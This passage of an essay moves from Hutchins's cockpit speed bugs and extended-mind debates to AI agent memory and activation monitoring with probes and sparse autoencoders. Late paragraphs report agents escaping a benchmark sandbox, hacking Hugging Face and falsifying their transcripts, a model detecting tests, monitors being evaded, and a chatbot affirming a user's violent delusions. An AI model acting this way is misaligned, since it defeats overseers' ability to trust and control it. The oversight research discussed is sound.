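Hutchins's best-known short example is in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995). An airliner's wings suit fast flight, so to fly slowly before landing, the crew enlarges them by extending slats and flaps, movable surfaces on the front and back edges. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, below which the plane gets closer to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Extending the surfaces at too high a speed puts a heavy load on them, so the crew has to make each change at close to the right speed. These speeds depend on the plane's weight, so the crew works them out for every landing.

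The plane in the example is a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, which has two pilots. One flies, and the other handles the radio, the checklists and the flap lever. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, before they get busy, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a display. If it is 121,600 pounds, she opens a booklet of cards at the page for 122,000. The card gives a minimum of 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40. She props the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot has an airspeed dial with four sliding pointers on its rim, called speed bugs, and moves them to those numbers. The flying pilot repeats the numbers as he hears them.

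As the plane slows, the needle on each dial moves towards the bugs. When it nears the one at 227, the flying pilot calls for the first change and the other pilot moves the lever. Neither has to recall 227 or read it from the scale, though they must remember which setting goes with which bug. On the final approach, they check the bugs on both dials against each other and against the card, and each confirms this aloud. At 500 feet, the other pilot calls out how far the speed is from the target so the flying pilot can watch other things.

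Another pointer, which pilots call the salmon bug because of its colour, marks the target speed. Its base is about ten knots wide on the relevant part of the scale, and the pilot who is not flying has to report any deviation of more than five knots. If the needle points at any part of the bug, she can see that the speed is close enough without subtracting. An engineer who wrote the specifications for the equivalent instrument on the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that they did not give the width of the base, so its usefulness for this check was an accident.

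Like Norman's shopping list, the bugs replace a hard task with an easier one, since a pilot only has to judge how close the needle is to a mark. Hutchins treats the bugs as part of how the cockpit remembers, and he thinks it is a mistake to call them a memory aid: "Speed bugs do not help pilots remember speeds". In his account, the crew creates a record inside the cockpit that lasts until they need it to guide their actions. An interruption is much less likely to move a bug than to make a pilot forget a number.

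Hutchins observed more than 100 flights and never saw a crew fail to set the speeds, though he acknowledges that this sometimes happens and can cause a fatal accident. His account is stylised, drawn from an airline's manual and his own experience. He did not compare crews with and without speed bugs, so the study gives good reasons to expect the arrangement to be reliable but does not measure how much each part contributes.

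### Following information from one medium to the next

Hutchins's method is to follow a piece of information as it changes form. Psychologists usually have to infer what happens inside a person's head, but an observer in a cockpit can see the card and the dials and hear what the pilots say. At each transfer, an investigator can ask what could be lost or altered and who would notice.

| Transfer | What could go wrong | Who could notice |
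|---|---|---|
| Weight display to card | The pilot opens the booklet at the wrong page | Either pilot, since the card also gives the weight and sits just below the display |
| Card to speech | She swaps two digits | The flying pilot, who can see the card |
| Speech to bug | He mishears the number or sets the bug at the wrong mark | His colleague, who hears him repeat the number and later compares the dials |
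| Bug to flap lever | He calls for a change at the wrong speed | His colleague, who should check the speed before moving the lever |

The answers depend partly on the medium. A spoken number doesn't last, so it is useful only if someone is listening, but it leaves the listener's eyes free. The card lasts, and it shows the speeds with the weight they were calculated for. A bug set at 128 also lasts but doesn't show that weight, so a pilot who doubts the setting has to go back to the card.

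Following the information can also reveal errors that the usual checks would miss. If the weight display is wrong, the card, the spoken numbers and the bugs will still match, so every comparison in the table will pass. Only a pilot with her own idea of what the plane should weigh is likely to notice.

Some checks are by-products of rules that probably had another purpose. Hutchins suspects that airlines have the non-flying pilot move the flap lever so that the flying pilot can keep his hands on the controls. The rule also gives a second person the chance to check the speed. A designer who let the flying pilot move the lever would remove that check, perhaps without realising it.

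### A system with no single owner

The extended mind thesis concerns whether something outside a person counts as part of that person's mind. Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, says that it therefore assumes a centre, the organism or its brain. Distributed cognition leaves open whether a system has one centre, several or none. Otto's notebook belongs to Otto, but the record of the landing speeds belongs to neither pilot in particular and would survive if either forgot the numbers. Distributed cognition also applies to all cognition, including interactions between areas of a single brain, while the extended mind thesis covers only cases in which thinking crosses the boundary of the body.

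Blomberg separates several claims that Hutchins tends to make together. One is that people and instruments jointly carry out computations that cognitive scientists should study. Others are that a person's cognitive processes can extend beyond the skin, and that a group can itself be a kind of agent that perceives and remembers. A researcher can accept that the group computes and reject the rest. Adams and Aizawa regard distributed cognition as a theory of naturally occurring computation, and Rupert allows that groups with tools may be computational systems of a sort. An investigator can therefore trace a speed from card to dial without claiming that anyone's mind extends beyond the skin.

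The investigator has to decide where the system stops. Hutchins places its boundaries where the flow of information drops sharply. Blomberg points out that this rule fits the navigation team badly, because the sailors taking bearings send only a few numbers over a telephone line. The rule therefore seems to put a boundary through the middle of the team.

Giere, a philosopher of science, proposes a different test in *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*. He counts whatever affects the particular results as part of the system and leaves out what merely allows it to run. He had spent time at a particle accelerator in Indiana, which he came to see as one large cognitive system. Its electricity comes from a power station that burns coal from the western United States, yet it would be silly to count a coal mine in Montana as part of the system. Under his test, the system includes the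 person who keeps the beam steady but not the miners. If the laboratory sent its data to a computer in Montana for processing, the system would extend to Montana.

Giere is inclined to include in a cognitive system anything that affects the quality of its results, even if nobody knows about it. An unsuspected power supply fault that distorted the readings would then be part of the system. This is strange as a claim about cognition, but it is sensible advice for explaining a bad reading. The best boundary also depends on the question. The cockpit is large enough for a study of how pilots use landing speeds, but a study of why the weight was wrong might have to include the people who loaded the plane.

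### Whether the word "cognitive" adds anything

Critics accept that cards, dials and pilots together cause the flaps to come out at the right speed, but they doubt that anyone learns more by calling the whole arrangement cognitive. Blomberg reports the complaint that the label is arbitrary and redundant, because social scientists already have ways to study organisations. Rupert adds that a group would need mental representations of its own to be a cognitive system, and he does not think marks on a chart qualify.

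Hutchins replies that he uses words such as "memory" literally. In a passage that Vaesen quotes in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, he says "It's not a metaphorical extension at all", because engineers modelled the computer on people working together with symbols, and psychologists then modelled the mind on the computer. On this account, the language of symbol processing fitted groups with tools before anyone applied it to individual minds. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, Hutchins accuses cognitive science of a category error for crediting the individual with properties that belong to a person working with tools and other people. If his history is right, it explains where the vocabulary came from, but a critic can still deny that a cockpit remembers as a pilot does.

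Hutchins concedes more in his later reply, where he describes distributed cognition as a perspective that makes no empirical claims. No experiment could prove or disprove it, although researchers who adopt it can form hypotheses and test them. Its value therefore depends on what it helps people find, and in the cockpit it helps a good deal. A purely physical description of a hand sliding a pointer around a rim would not reveal that the pointer now matches a number on a card, or that the other dial could expose a mistake. An investigator has to describe the parts by the information they carry to see either fact. But Adams, Aizawa and Rupert can all accept such a description, so it justifies Hutchins's method but not his use of the word "cognitive".

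Blomberg tentatively suggests that there would be a better reason to treat a group as a cognitive system in its own right if its activity depended on representations that no member recognised as representing anything. An explanation based only on what the members thought and said would then leave something out.

### Giere on knowledge and responsibility

Giere accepts distributed cognition but not group minds. "Cognition" is mainly a specialist's word, so he thinks scientists may extend it to instruments while keeping the everyday meaning of "mind". At the accelerator, the people, detectors and computers jointly gather the data, but only the people learn the result. When no individual could have produced a finding alone, Giere suggests saying "It has been scientifically established that p", which avoids having to say that the group as a whole knows it. In another of his examples, which Vaesen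 discusses, a person with a desktop computer can quickly multiply two ten-digit numbers, but it would be odd to say that the person and computer together regret forgetting the answer.

Giere takes a similar view of blame. F. Allan Hanson proposed sharing moral responsibility among the people and objects that jointly produce an outcome. Giere (2008) replies in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* that an object is not responsible just because the outcome could not have happened without it. If a loose marker on the airspeed dial slips and a plane lands too fast, the marker is part of the explanation, but any blame falls on people, such as the pilots or whoever maintained the dial.

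Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, uses distributed cognition to argue that delusions can be spread across a person and a chatbot. One example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle in 2021 with a loaded crossbow after telling a chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot had affirmed his delusions and assured him that the plan was viable. Someone could accept Osler's explanation of how his delusions grew and still agree with Giere that only people, whether Chail or the chatbot's makers, can be responsible for what followed.

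Vaesen argues that Giere's compromise is unstable, and uses the Hubble Space Telescope to show why. Suppose the job of the telescope and its scientists, Φ, is to produce knowledge, and that it has four steps:

Φ: φ₁ → φ₂ → φ₃ → φ₄

Here φ₁ is capturing data, φ₂ is sending it to Earth, φ₃ is putting it into a form people can use and φ₄ is turning it into knowledge. Vaesen assumes that no single part of a system does the whole system's job, just as no single part of a watch keeps time. But if only people can turn data into knowledge, as Giere holds, then φ₄ is already the whole job. It would then be simpler to describe two systems, an instrument that produces data and a scientist who produces knowledge from it. Giere wanted to replace this traditional picture of an individual thinker using equipment.

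Giere could answer that the telescope helps to produce knowledge even though only people possess it. Vaesen rejects this reply because correct data becomes knowledge only through justification, which on Giere's assumptions a person has to supply.

The argument is effective against Giere's claims about science, but it depends on treating knowledge as the system's product. The goal in the cockpit is to have the flaps out at the right speed, and under the normal procedure neither pilot does that alone. Vaesen himself notes that researchers developed distributed cognition to study thinking that guides action, such as navigation. Even if we divide the telescope system in two, we would still have to explain how the detectors and relay satellites had altered the signal to explain why an astronomer's conclusion was correct.

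### Why knowing the parts is not enough

Hutchins concludes that a complete theory of individual human memory would not explain how the cockpit keeps track of its speeds. An invented example with two crews shows that this is true whether or not the cockpit counts as cognitive. In both crews, the pilot who is not flying sets the landing-speed bug incorrectly on one flight in 100. The pilots later compare their dials, without looking back at the card, and notice nine out of ten mismatches.

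In one crew, the flying pilot sets his own bug from the card. If his colleague makes a mistake, the dials disagree, and the mistake goes unnoticed on only about one flight in 1,000. In the other crew, the flying pilot copies his colleague's dial, which Hutchins mentions as a possibility. The dials then agree, so comparing them doesn't expose the mistake, and it goes unnoticed on one flight in 100. The pilots are equally careful and the instruments are identical, but the second crew misses ten times as many errors because the flying pilot copied the dial instead of reading the card. People who want to monitor AI agents as whole systems rely on the same kind of reasoning.

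Explaining the difference does not require a group mind. According to Blomberg, critics who want to explain a group through its members also include how the members communicate. Once they have described who reads what from where, they have described the organisation that Hutchins wanted them to study. They would still need to study the individual pilots, because nobody could predict from how information moves around the cockpit that a pilot will misplace a bug on one flight in 100.

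## Whether an AI agent's memory and tools count as part of its cognition

Clark and Chalmers could take for granted that Otto's brain was inside him and his notebook was not. An AI agent has no comparable physical boundary. The model may run on servers in several cities while the harness and memory store sit on someone's laptop, and all of them are software and data. Anyone who says the memory store is outside the agent has to define the agent's boundary and explain why it matters.

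Researchers draw the boundary in different places. Van Duijn and colleagues count the harness as part of the agent, so anything the harness manages is arguably inside the boundary too. The 2025 survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* separates "LLM memory", which works on the model's own internal state, from "agent memory", an external store of records that grows as the agent works. This distinction doesn't depend on where the memory is stored. If developers move an enlarged cache of a model's stored activations into separate storage, the survey still classes it as LLM memory because its purpose is to expand what the model can represent.

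The most demanding choice is to count only the weights and activations as inside, because including any other part then needs an argument. Starting from the model plus the harness includes the notes file by definition. But even the narrow boundary fits the comparison with Otto badly. Otto still knows what he was doing a minute ago without his notebook, while a model without its context has only what it learned in training and no record of the current task.

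### Six candidates

One of the conditions on Otto's notebook, past endorsement, must be weaker for an AI agent because nobody knows whether a model consciously accepts anything. It could require, for example, that the agent itself recorded the information in the course of its work. Mutual manipulability, which requires changes to run in both directions, applies unchanged. The candidates compare as follows when the boundary is drawn around the model.

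| Candidate | Regular use | Easy access | Automatic endorsement | Past endorsement | Mutual manipulability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Yes, it is in the context for every later word | Yes, with no search | Mostly, though models sometimes correct earlier steps | Yes, the model wrote it | Passes when the answer depends on the written steps | Strongest candidate |
| Notes file loaded at every session | Yes, the harness loads it | Yes, up to the loading limit | Usually | Partly, since people and clean-up jobs can edit it | Passes: an edited line changes behaviour, and new instructions lead to new lines | Close to Otto's notebook |
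| Searched database | Varies with the agent | Only if the search finds the right item | Usually, once the item is in the context | Only for records the agent wrote | Passes if the agent also writes to it | Borderline |
| Web search | On some tasks | Yes, but pages change and disappear | Unwise, since anyone can write a page | No | Weak: a new task changes the query but not the web | Tool |
| Code interpreter | On tasks with calculations | Yes | Usually | Does not apply to a new result | Passes: a faulty interpreter changes the answer, and a new sum changes what it computes | Part of a calculation, but not a belief |
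| Another agent | On jobs the agent divides up | By message, with a wait | Varies | No | Passes: each responds to the other's messages | Better described as a team |

Few of these answers are a clear yes or no, so Heersmink's degrees of integration fit the results better than a strict division between mind and tool.

The cup problem gives the clearest case for counting the chain of thought as part of a model's cognition. If someone changed the ball's written position halfway through, the model would probably give a different final answer, and a different list of swaps would lead it to write different positions. A person who tracked the ball in silent speech would be thinking, so by the parity principle the model's written steps should count too. Adams and Aizawa could object that the words in the chain have only derived content. There is also a problem when a model could have reached its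 answer without the steps. Editing them may then change nothing, in which case the chain fails half of the manipulability test.

Rupert's telephone directory objection applies to web search. If ready access and acceptance were enough to make information a belief, an agent with a search tool would already believe everything on the web, including pages that contradict each other.

The code interpreter fits the four conditions poorly because, as Drayson pointed out, Clark and Chalmers wrote them for dispositional beliefs. It has more in common with the pen and paper in Menary's long multiplication. Floridi and Chiriatti reported that GPT-3, an early model, answered 50000 when they asked it to solve x + 40000 = 100000, and they suggested that people would do better with a phone app. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) reply in *ChatGPT, extended* that an app is an outside tool for people too, so it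 would be odd to expect a model to manage without one.

A second agent resembles one partner in the interdependent couple that Clark and Chalmers imagined, but it has its own context and instructions and may misunderstand the first agent. Hutchins's approach handles this case more easily because it doesn't require deciding which agent the result belongs to.

### Who starts the search

Smart and two colleagues, one of them the philosopher Andy Clark, built a test case called Digital Andy, a chatbot meant to answer as Clark would. They cut 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words in all, into passages and stored them in a database. When a user asks a question, an app finds the five sections or twenty paragraphs closest to it in meaning, adds them to the prompt and sends everything to an OpenAI model, whose weights stay the same throughout.

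They had two reasons to doubt that the database was part of an extended mind. The first is redundancy. The same model gave reasonable answers to some questions when they only told it to impersonate Clark and gave it no passages, so it must have learned about his work in training. Otto has no second copy of the address in his head. They respond by imagining that Inga starts using a notebook even though she could have remembered the address. As long as she relies on what she reads, the notebook guides her exactly as Otto's guides him. If she read the page and ignored it, the notebook would not count as part of her mind. Digital Andy seemed to use its passages. When asked about a puzzle called the Dark Room Problem, the model alone missed the connection with predictive processing, a theory central to Clark's work, but it made the connection when given the passages.

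They find the other feature harder to dismiss. Otto decides to open his notebook, but Digital Andy's model never decides to search. The app receives the question, runs the search, calls the model and displays the reply, so one could just as well say that the model is part of the app's extended system. They therefore conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though according to a footnote this is the lead author's view and not all his colleagues agree. Newer systems avoid the problem because the model itself decides when to search. In some designs, it searches when its word probabilities suggest that its answer will be poor.

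This test would exclude memories that people recall without deciding to. A smell can remind someone of their childhood kitchen, for example, and we still consider that memory theirs. The test also reverses the order in the table. It would exclude a notes file that the harness loads automatically but include a database that the model seldom chooses to search, even though the notes file probably affects far more of what the agent does.

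Mainen is more willing to count outside stores as part of a cognitive system. In *The Library Theorem* (2026), he argues that a transformer with an indexed file system is "a different cognitive system", because the combination reaches results exponentially more efficiently than either part could alone. This holds only if the model actually consults the store and treats it as authoritative. A model that skips the index and relies on its own answer is working as a closed system, whatever files it has. The condition is sensible, but the gain in efficiency doesn't show that the store is part of the system's cognition. A scholar with a catalogue finds books far faster than one who searches the shelves, yet Rupert would call the catalogue a tool she uses rather than part of her cognition.

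### Speed of access as a test

In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) turn regular use and easy access into an engineering requirement. They argue that a store can serve as an agent's working memory only if looking something up is fast compared with a step of reasoning, which takes a model about a second. A store that runs in the same process as the agent's software answers in about 100 microseconds, while a typical cloud database takes about 110 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times as long.

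If memory may take up a share β of the total time, a reasoning step lasts r and one lookup costs c, then the number of lookups an agent can afford per step is:

f = (β / (1 − β)) × (r / c)

For β = 0.1 and r = 1 second, the fast store allows about 953 lookups per step, while the cloud database allows 0.36 when c includes the time to convert the query into numbers for the search. An agent that uses the cloud database therefore has to ration its lookups.

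Khan and Lipizzi tested whether memory speed changes an agent's behaviour by giving agents a guard that checks, before each action, whether the agent has already done the same thing. They fixed the time the guard could spend on memory in each turn and varied only how fast the memory store answered. With the fast store, agents repeated none of 12 actions. With an added delay of 15 milliseconds they repeated about 1.5 on average, and with 110 milliseconds they repeated 7.2. The delay caused the repeats, but the time limit accounts for much of the effect, because at 110 milliseconds the guard did not have time for even one lookup. With a longer limit, the guard would presumably have prevented the repeats even with the slow store.

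Speed was also not enough. In another experiment, four GPT-5-class models had too little context to hold a whole conversation. They recalled none of five facts without a store, and between 3.6 and 4.8 on average with a fast one. The agents saved up to 17 items but searched the store only once per run, and every fact they missed was in the store but not in the search results. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that speed makes a store eligible to be part of an agent's mind, and that the software around the model has to make the agent consult the store and act on what it finds.

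Khan and Lipizzi's test compares a store's speed with the pace of reasoning, so a 110-millisecond database would be working memory for a sufficiently slow thinker. They accept this strange consequence. A company could make a distant database part of its agent's working memory by switching to a slower model. The test also puts Otto's notebook in long-term memory, because turning to a page takes seconds. Khan and Lipizzi concede to Adams and Aizawa that no measurement of closeness or speed can prove that something is part of a cognitive process. They claim only that a fast store does the same job as the context, which engineers already call working memory.

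### Surroundings as memory

Agents can also use their surroundings as memory when nobody has given them a store. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, studied small programs that learn by trial and error. They define an artifact as a present observation o that guarantees some different observation o′ at an earlier time:

P(o′ at time t′ | o at time t) = 1, where t′ is earlier than t

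Martin and colleagues prove that when a history contains an artifact, at least one earlier observation can be removed from the record without losing any information about what comes next. For example, a reader who finds a folded corner in her book knows that she must have seen that page unfolded before.

In one set of experiments, a program learned to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid while seeing only the squares around it. Its memory was measured by the number of weights it could adjust. When the shortest path to the goal was visible, a program with 16 weights for each possible action earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no visible path. Without the path, the simpler of the two types of program tested needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal.

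But the experimenters drew that path, and it showed the program where to go rather than where it had been, as a memory would. The path also passes only half of the manipulability test, because the program's movements didn't change it. A later experiment came closer to memory because the program's own movements left a trail that slowly faded. In that experiment, a program with 256 weights matched a larger one that had no trail. With 400 weights, the evidence was weaker and not statistically significant.

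An embedded theorist could accept all of this and say that the trail reduced what the program had to remember. These programs were also far simpler than language models, and they were still learning as they moved. For AI agents, the result mainly suggests a possibility. The programs came to benefit from the trail although no one rewarded them for leaving it. A coding agent might similarly be guided by files left over from its earlier work, even if no one thinks of those files as its memory.

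### Threads and characters

So far the model has played the role of Otto. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people who chat with an AI system are talking to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation memory, rather than to the model. He calls this entity a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs, meaning that observers can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs, whether or not it has a mind.

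In a review of the paper, Congdon explains how Chalmers concludes by elimination that people talk to a thread. Chalmers rules out the model because its weights are only numbers, which compute nothing until hardware runs them. He rules out a particular machine because providers move conversations between machines. He also rules out a virtual copy of one model running across several machines, because a service can switch models partway through a conversation and the conversational partner seems to survive. That leaves the thread, a series of running copies in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on many machines but is still a real thing that customers can fill.

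The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks a shared transcript is not enough to make such an entity persist. He imagines a doctor who promises patients that they will always see the same doctor, because any replacement will have full transcripts of their appointments, though they would obviously be seeing a different doctor. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* replies that two doctors differ in much besides their notes, while two copies of a model have the same weights and read the same text. This reply works for identical copies but is weaker when a service switches to a different model. Congdon takes the switching further and imagines two models taking turns word by word. He expects the result to be coherent, and concludes that if threads exist at all, each lasts for a single token.

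*The Formula* reports another proposal, from Beckmann and Butlin, that the mental state is in the model's cached values, not in the text. If the cache is lost, the model can rebuild it by rereading the transcript. Birch answers that a plausible continuation of the same conversation is not enough to make a mental state persist.

Counting agents is harder when they have memory stores than in a single chat. The online shop's agent worked in one conversation on Tuesday and another on Monday, connected only by a line in its store. If a thread is a conversation's history, the shop used two quasi-agents, and the second received a note from the first. If the thread instead continues through the store, two sessions that open the same store at the same moment both continue it, so one agent becomes two.

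In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) locate the mind in the conversation. They argue that characters, the person-like things that models play, emerge as the user and the model each try to predict the other. They borrow Daniel Dennett's standard that mental states are real if attributing them predicts behaviour more efficiently than tracking the physical details does.

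By this standard, a queen in a game of Dungeons & Dragons has no mind of her own, because the other players can predict her just as well by thinking about the person who plays her. Keeling and Street argue that there is no such person behind an AI character, because the model doesn't behave like anyone in particular outside of dialogue. They also argue that two users can test their predictions about a character against its replies, which sets it apart from Wilson, the volleyball a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways would have no reason to agree about what Wilson would do next. Since the character exists in the conversation, different models can take turns producing it if their dispositions are similar enough. It can also change gradually and remain the same character, though a prompt that suddenly overturns its personality may replace it with a new one.

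Keeling and Street do not defend Dennett's standard, and readers who reject it have little reason to accept their conclusion. Their account also fits chat conversations better than agents working on tasks. They allow another model to take the user's place, but much of what a coding agent reads overnight is file contents and error messages, which cannot form expectations as a user can. When the same bad behavior appears in thousands of conversations at once, an overseer will also want to know about the training that produced it, and Keeling and Street agree that training shapes a model's default character.

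### Whether oversight needs the answer

If Clark and Rupert investigated the shop's pricing fault together, Clark might say that the agent's extended memory had lost a deadline, while Rupert might say that the agent had relied on a note with the deadline missing. They would still list the same causes: the weights, Monday's context, the shortened line, the clean-up job that shortened it and the lack of a compulsory test. If they restored "until Friday" and reran the session, they would measure the same drop in errors.

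Their disagreement doesn't affect the mathematics either. In the equations for the agent's loop, the store affects the next action only through what the agent retrieves into its context. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) makes the same distinction, writing M for the whole store and m(t) for what the agent retrieves from it at one step. Predicting the action requires m(t), while explaining why the agent retrieved it requires M. Calling M part of the agent's mind doesn't change any of these terms. Khan and Lipizzi similarly say that their measurements are valid even if the reader rejects the idea of the extended mind.

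The boundary of a mind would be a bad place for overseers to stop tracing the causes of an action, even if they need to stop somewhere because the causes are endless. A web page that an agent reads once fails nearly every condition in the table, but it could still cause the worst thing the agent ever does. Giere's test, which counts whatever affects the particular result, is more useful, and overseers can apply it without deciding what is cognitive.

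This argument seems right about explaining and preventing particular failures, but it is less complete when people have to decide what counts as "the agent" for some other purpose.

### Where the boundary might still matter

One such purpose is certification. A laboratory might test an agent in January, with an empty memory store, and certify it as safe for handling customers' accounts. By June the store might hold 400 notes. A certificate for the model alone would still cover the same object, but if the certificate covers the model together with its memory, the laboratory has never tested the system now in use. The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 show that this distinction matters in practice, because a certificate for the model alone would have remained accurate while the product got worse.

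Philosophers can point out that "the agent" is ambiguous, but a laboratory can remove the ambiguity by recording which model and harness versions it tested, what the memory store contained and who could write to it. How much to record depends on what changes the agent's behaviour, which is again a question about causes. One benefit of the extended view is that it makes people less likely to assume that "the agent" means only the model.

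Replacing an agent's memory store raises the question of whether it is still the same agent. Suppose a company has used an agent for six months without trouble and gives it permission to make payments. The company then swaps its memory store for another department's. Someone who identifies the agent with the model would say it is still the same agent. For Keeling and Street, the answer would depend on whether the agent's dispositions had carried over. It is unclear how Chalmers's view applies, because he ties the entity to conversations and many conversations draw on the same store.

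The company can't wait for philosophers to agree, but it can ask whether six good months with the old notes are evidence of how the agent will behave with the new ones. Those months are weak evidence if the old notes included warnings about duplicate invoices that the new ones lack. The same reasoning applies when a company shuts down an agent that misbehaved but keeps its memory store, because the next agent to use that store will inherit what the first one wrote. Identity may matter more if an agent can have interests of its own, but an overseer deciding on permissions only needs to predict how the agent will behave.

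The conditions on the notebook are more directly useful for questions of trust. Zhou and colleagues count it as an advantage of outside stores that people can inspect them, but an agent that automatically endorses what it reads does not check it. An overseer can therefore use automatic endorsement to identify the stores where a false entry can do harm because nothing in the agent would stop it. The notes file scores higher on the four conditions than any other lasting store in the table, so it most needs a check from outside the agent.

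## The case for looking inside the model

The argument for activation monitoring depends on the fact that a saved note can affect an agent's actions only through the model's activations. Something has to place the note in the context, and the model then has to turn that context into activations before it can produce any output.

In the equations for the agent's loop, one function f turns the weights θ and the context c(t) into an action. For a single token, f has two stages:

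h(t) = g(θ, c(t))

a(t) = k(θ, h(t))

Here h(t) stands for all the activations the model computes. The memory store appears in neither line, and anything retrieved from it can affect a(t) only through h(t). If two different stores led to exactly the same activations, the model would assign the same next-token probabilities in both cases. A note, web page, tool result or message from another agent can therefore change what the model is likely to do only by changing some activation. This lets an overseer monitor activations in a single place instead of having to know about every file that matters.

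This follows from how the model computes, so it needs no experimental support. But it shows only that every influence reaches the point being monitored. A large model computes thousands of numbers per token in each of dozens of layers, and a monitor usually checks them for a few patterns. Experiments are needed to show whether the monitor recognises the influences that reach it.

### What activations add to the text

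A complete copy of the context has the same advantage, since a note cannot affect the model's choice without appearing there. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a short proof that activations add no information to it. Let O be everything the model has read, A the activations and Y whatever the monitor is trying to predict. Because a fixed rule computes A from O,

I(Y; A | O) = 0

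Someone who already knows O learns nothing more about Y from A, so a reader with the full text and unlimited ability could do at least as well as any monitor inside the model.

Real readers are limited, and Gao accepts that activations can help them. A context may run to hundreds of pages, and an overseer who finds a suspicious line still has to guess whether it affected the model. The activations reflect how the model processed that line. *Doomed from the Start* (2026), which studies how to stop hopeless agent runs early, compared a monitor that read activations with one that saw only behaviour. With the same recall target, the activation monitor produced savings of 41.6% on an online shopping task, and the behavioural monitor 9.9%. Adding the behavioural measures to the activation monitor did not improve it. However, the behavioural monitor used only a few easily computed measures, and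 a capable model reading the whole transcript might have come closer to the activation monitor's result.

Sometimes the overseer does not have the full text, as with the encrypted item in a compacted Codex conversation. A monitor running alongside the model on OpenAI's servers could still read the activations that the item produces in the model.

Activation monitoring also does not depend on what the model writes. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had looked into ways of falsifying their own transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of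 the transcripts it evaluated. Henry found no mention of activations in either METR's report or OpenAI's. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Reading activations requires access to the running model, which most companies that use AI agents do not have.

Henry's best example of what internal access can add comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80 of them it said that it suspected a test. Researchers took the difference v between the activations for pairs of phrases, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then subtracted a multiple of it while the model worked:

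h′ = h − αv

This is called steering. The steered model voiced its suspicion less often, and with some choices of v it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios. Steering with random directions had neither effect. The model's written reasoning had already revealed its suspicion, so steering added an estimate of how the model would act without that suspicion. Even with the worst choice of v, the model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, which had done so in about 11% of scenarios.

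A model might also learn to hide what it computes. Henry reports that Bailey and colleagues reduced one monitor's detection rate to zero. However, they needed either access to the monitor or control over the model's training, and an agent that only edits its transcript has neither.

### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest activation monitor is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the activations h at some layer and estimates the probability that a statement y is true, such as "the agent needs a tool":

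p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from w, then adds the results and a constant b. The function σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, if there are only two activations, h = (2, −1), with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82. Researchers train w and b on labelled examples without changing the model's own weights.

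According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's layers contain, and later turned them into safety monitors. Probes need little extra computation because, as *GateWatch* (2026) points out, the model has already computed the activations. Gao tested copying one layer's activations from a model with 7 billion weights and found no detectable delay for a single request. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

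*GateWatch* also points out that an ordinary probe's decisions are hard to interpret. It gives some weight to every activation, and a single activation usually takes part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It converts h into a much longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero at any moment, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

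ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function φ sets weak features to zero. In a common version, training adjusts the matrices W and constants b to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then label a feature, for example as "passwords", by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. A linear probe can take z as its input instead of h, so a person can see which labelled features raised the score.

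### Tatsat and Shater's test on tool decisions

In their May 2026 study *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater combined the two methods to monitor agents just before they act. Both work at Barclays, a bank, where an agent might place a trade that nobody can reverse by the time it appears in a log.

Their data came from records of multi-step agent work that NVIDIA published. They cut each record at the points where the agent had to decide what to do next and gave the model only the text up to the cut. They used the next action in the record to determine whether the step needed a tool. If it did, they sorted the tool by keyword into one of three risk levels. The low level contained 920 tools, mostly for searching and looking things up. The medium level had 27, such as tools that write files, and the high level had 21, such as those that send email, delete accounts or run shell commands.

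Tatsat and Shater ran two models with public weights on this text, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. They read activations from six layers in the first model and four in the second, averaging them over the last 32 tokens before each decision. They then converted these averages into features with existing sparse autoencoders. One linear probe on the features predicted whether the step needed a tool, and another predicted the risk level. They also trained probes directly on the activations. The table compares both kinds of probe with a monitor that always gives the most common answer, whose scores are calculated from the published counts.

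| Accuracy on unseen records | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool need: always "needed" | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| Tool need: sparse-autoencoder probe | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool need: plain probe | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Risk: always "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| Risk: sparse-autoencoder probe | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk: plain probe | 94.0% | 96.3% |

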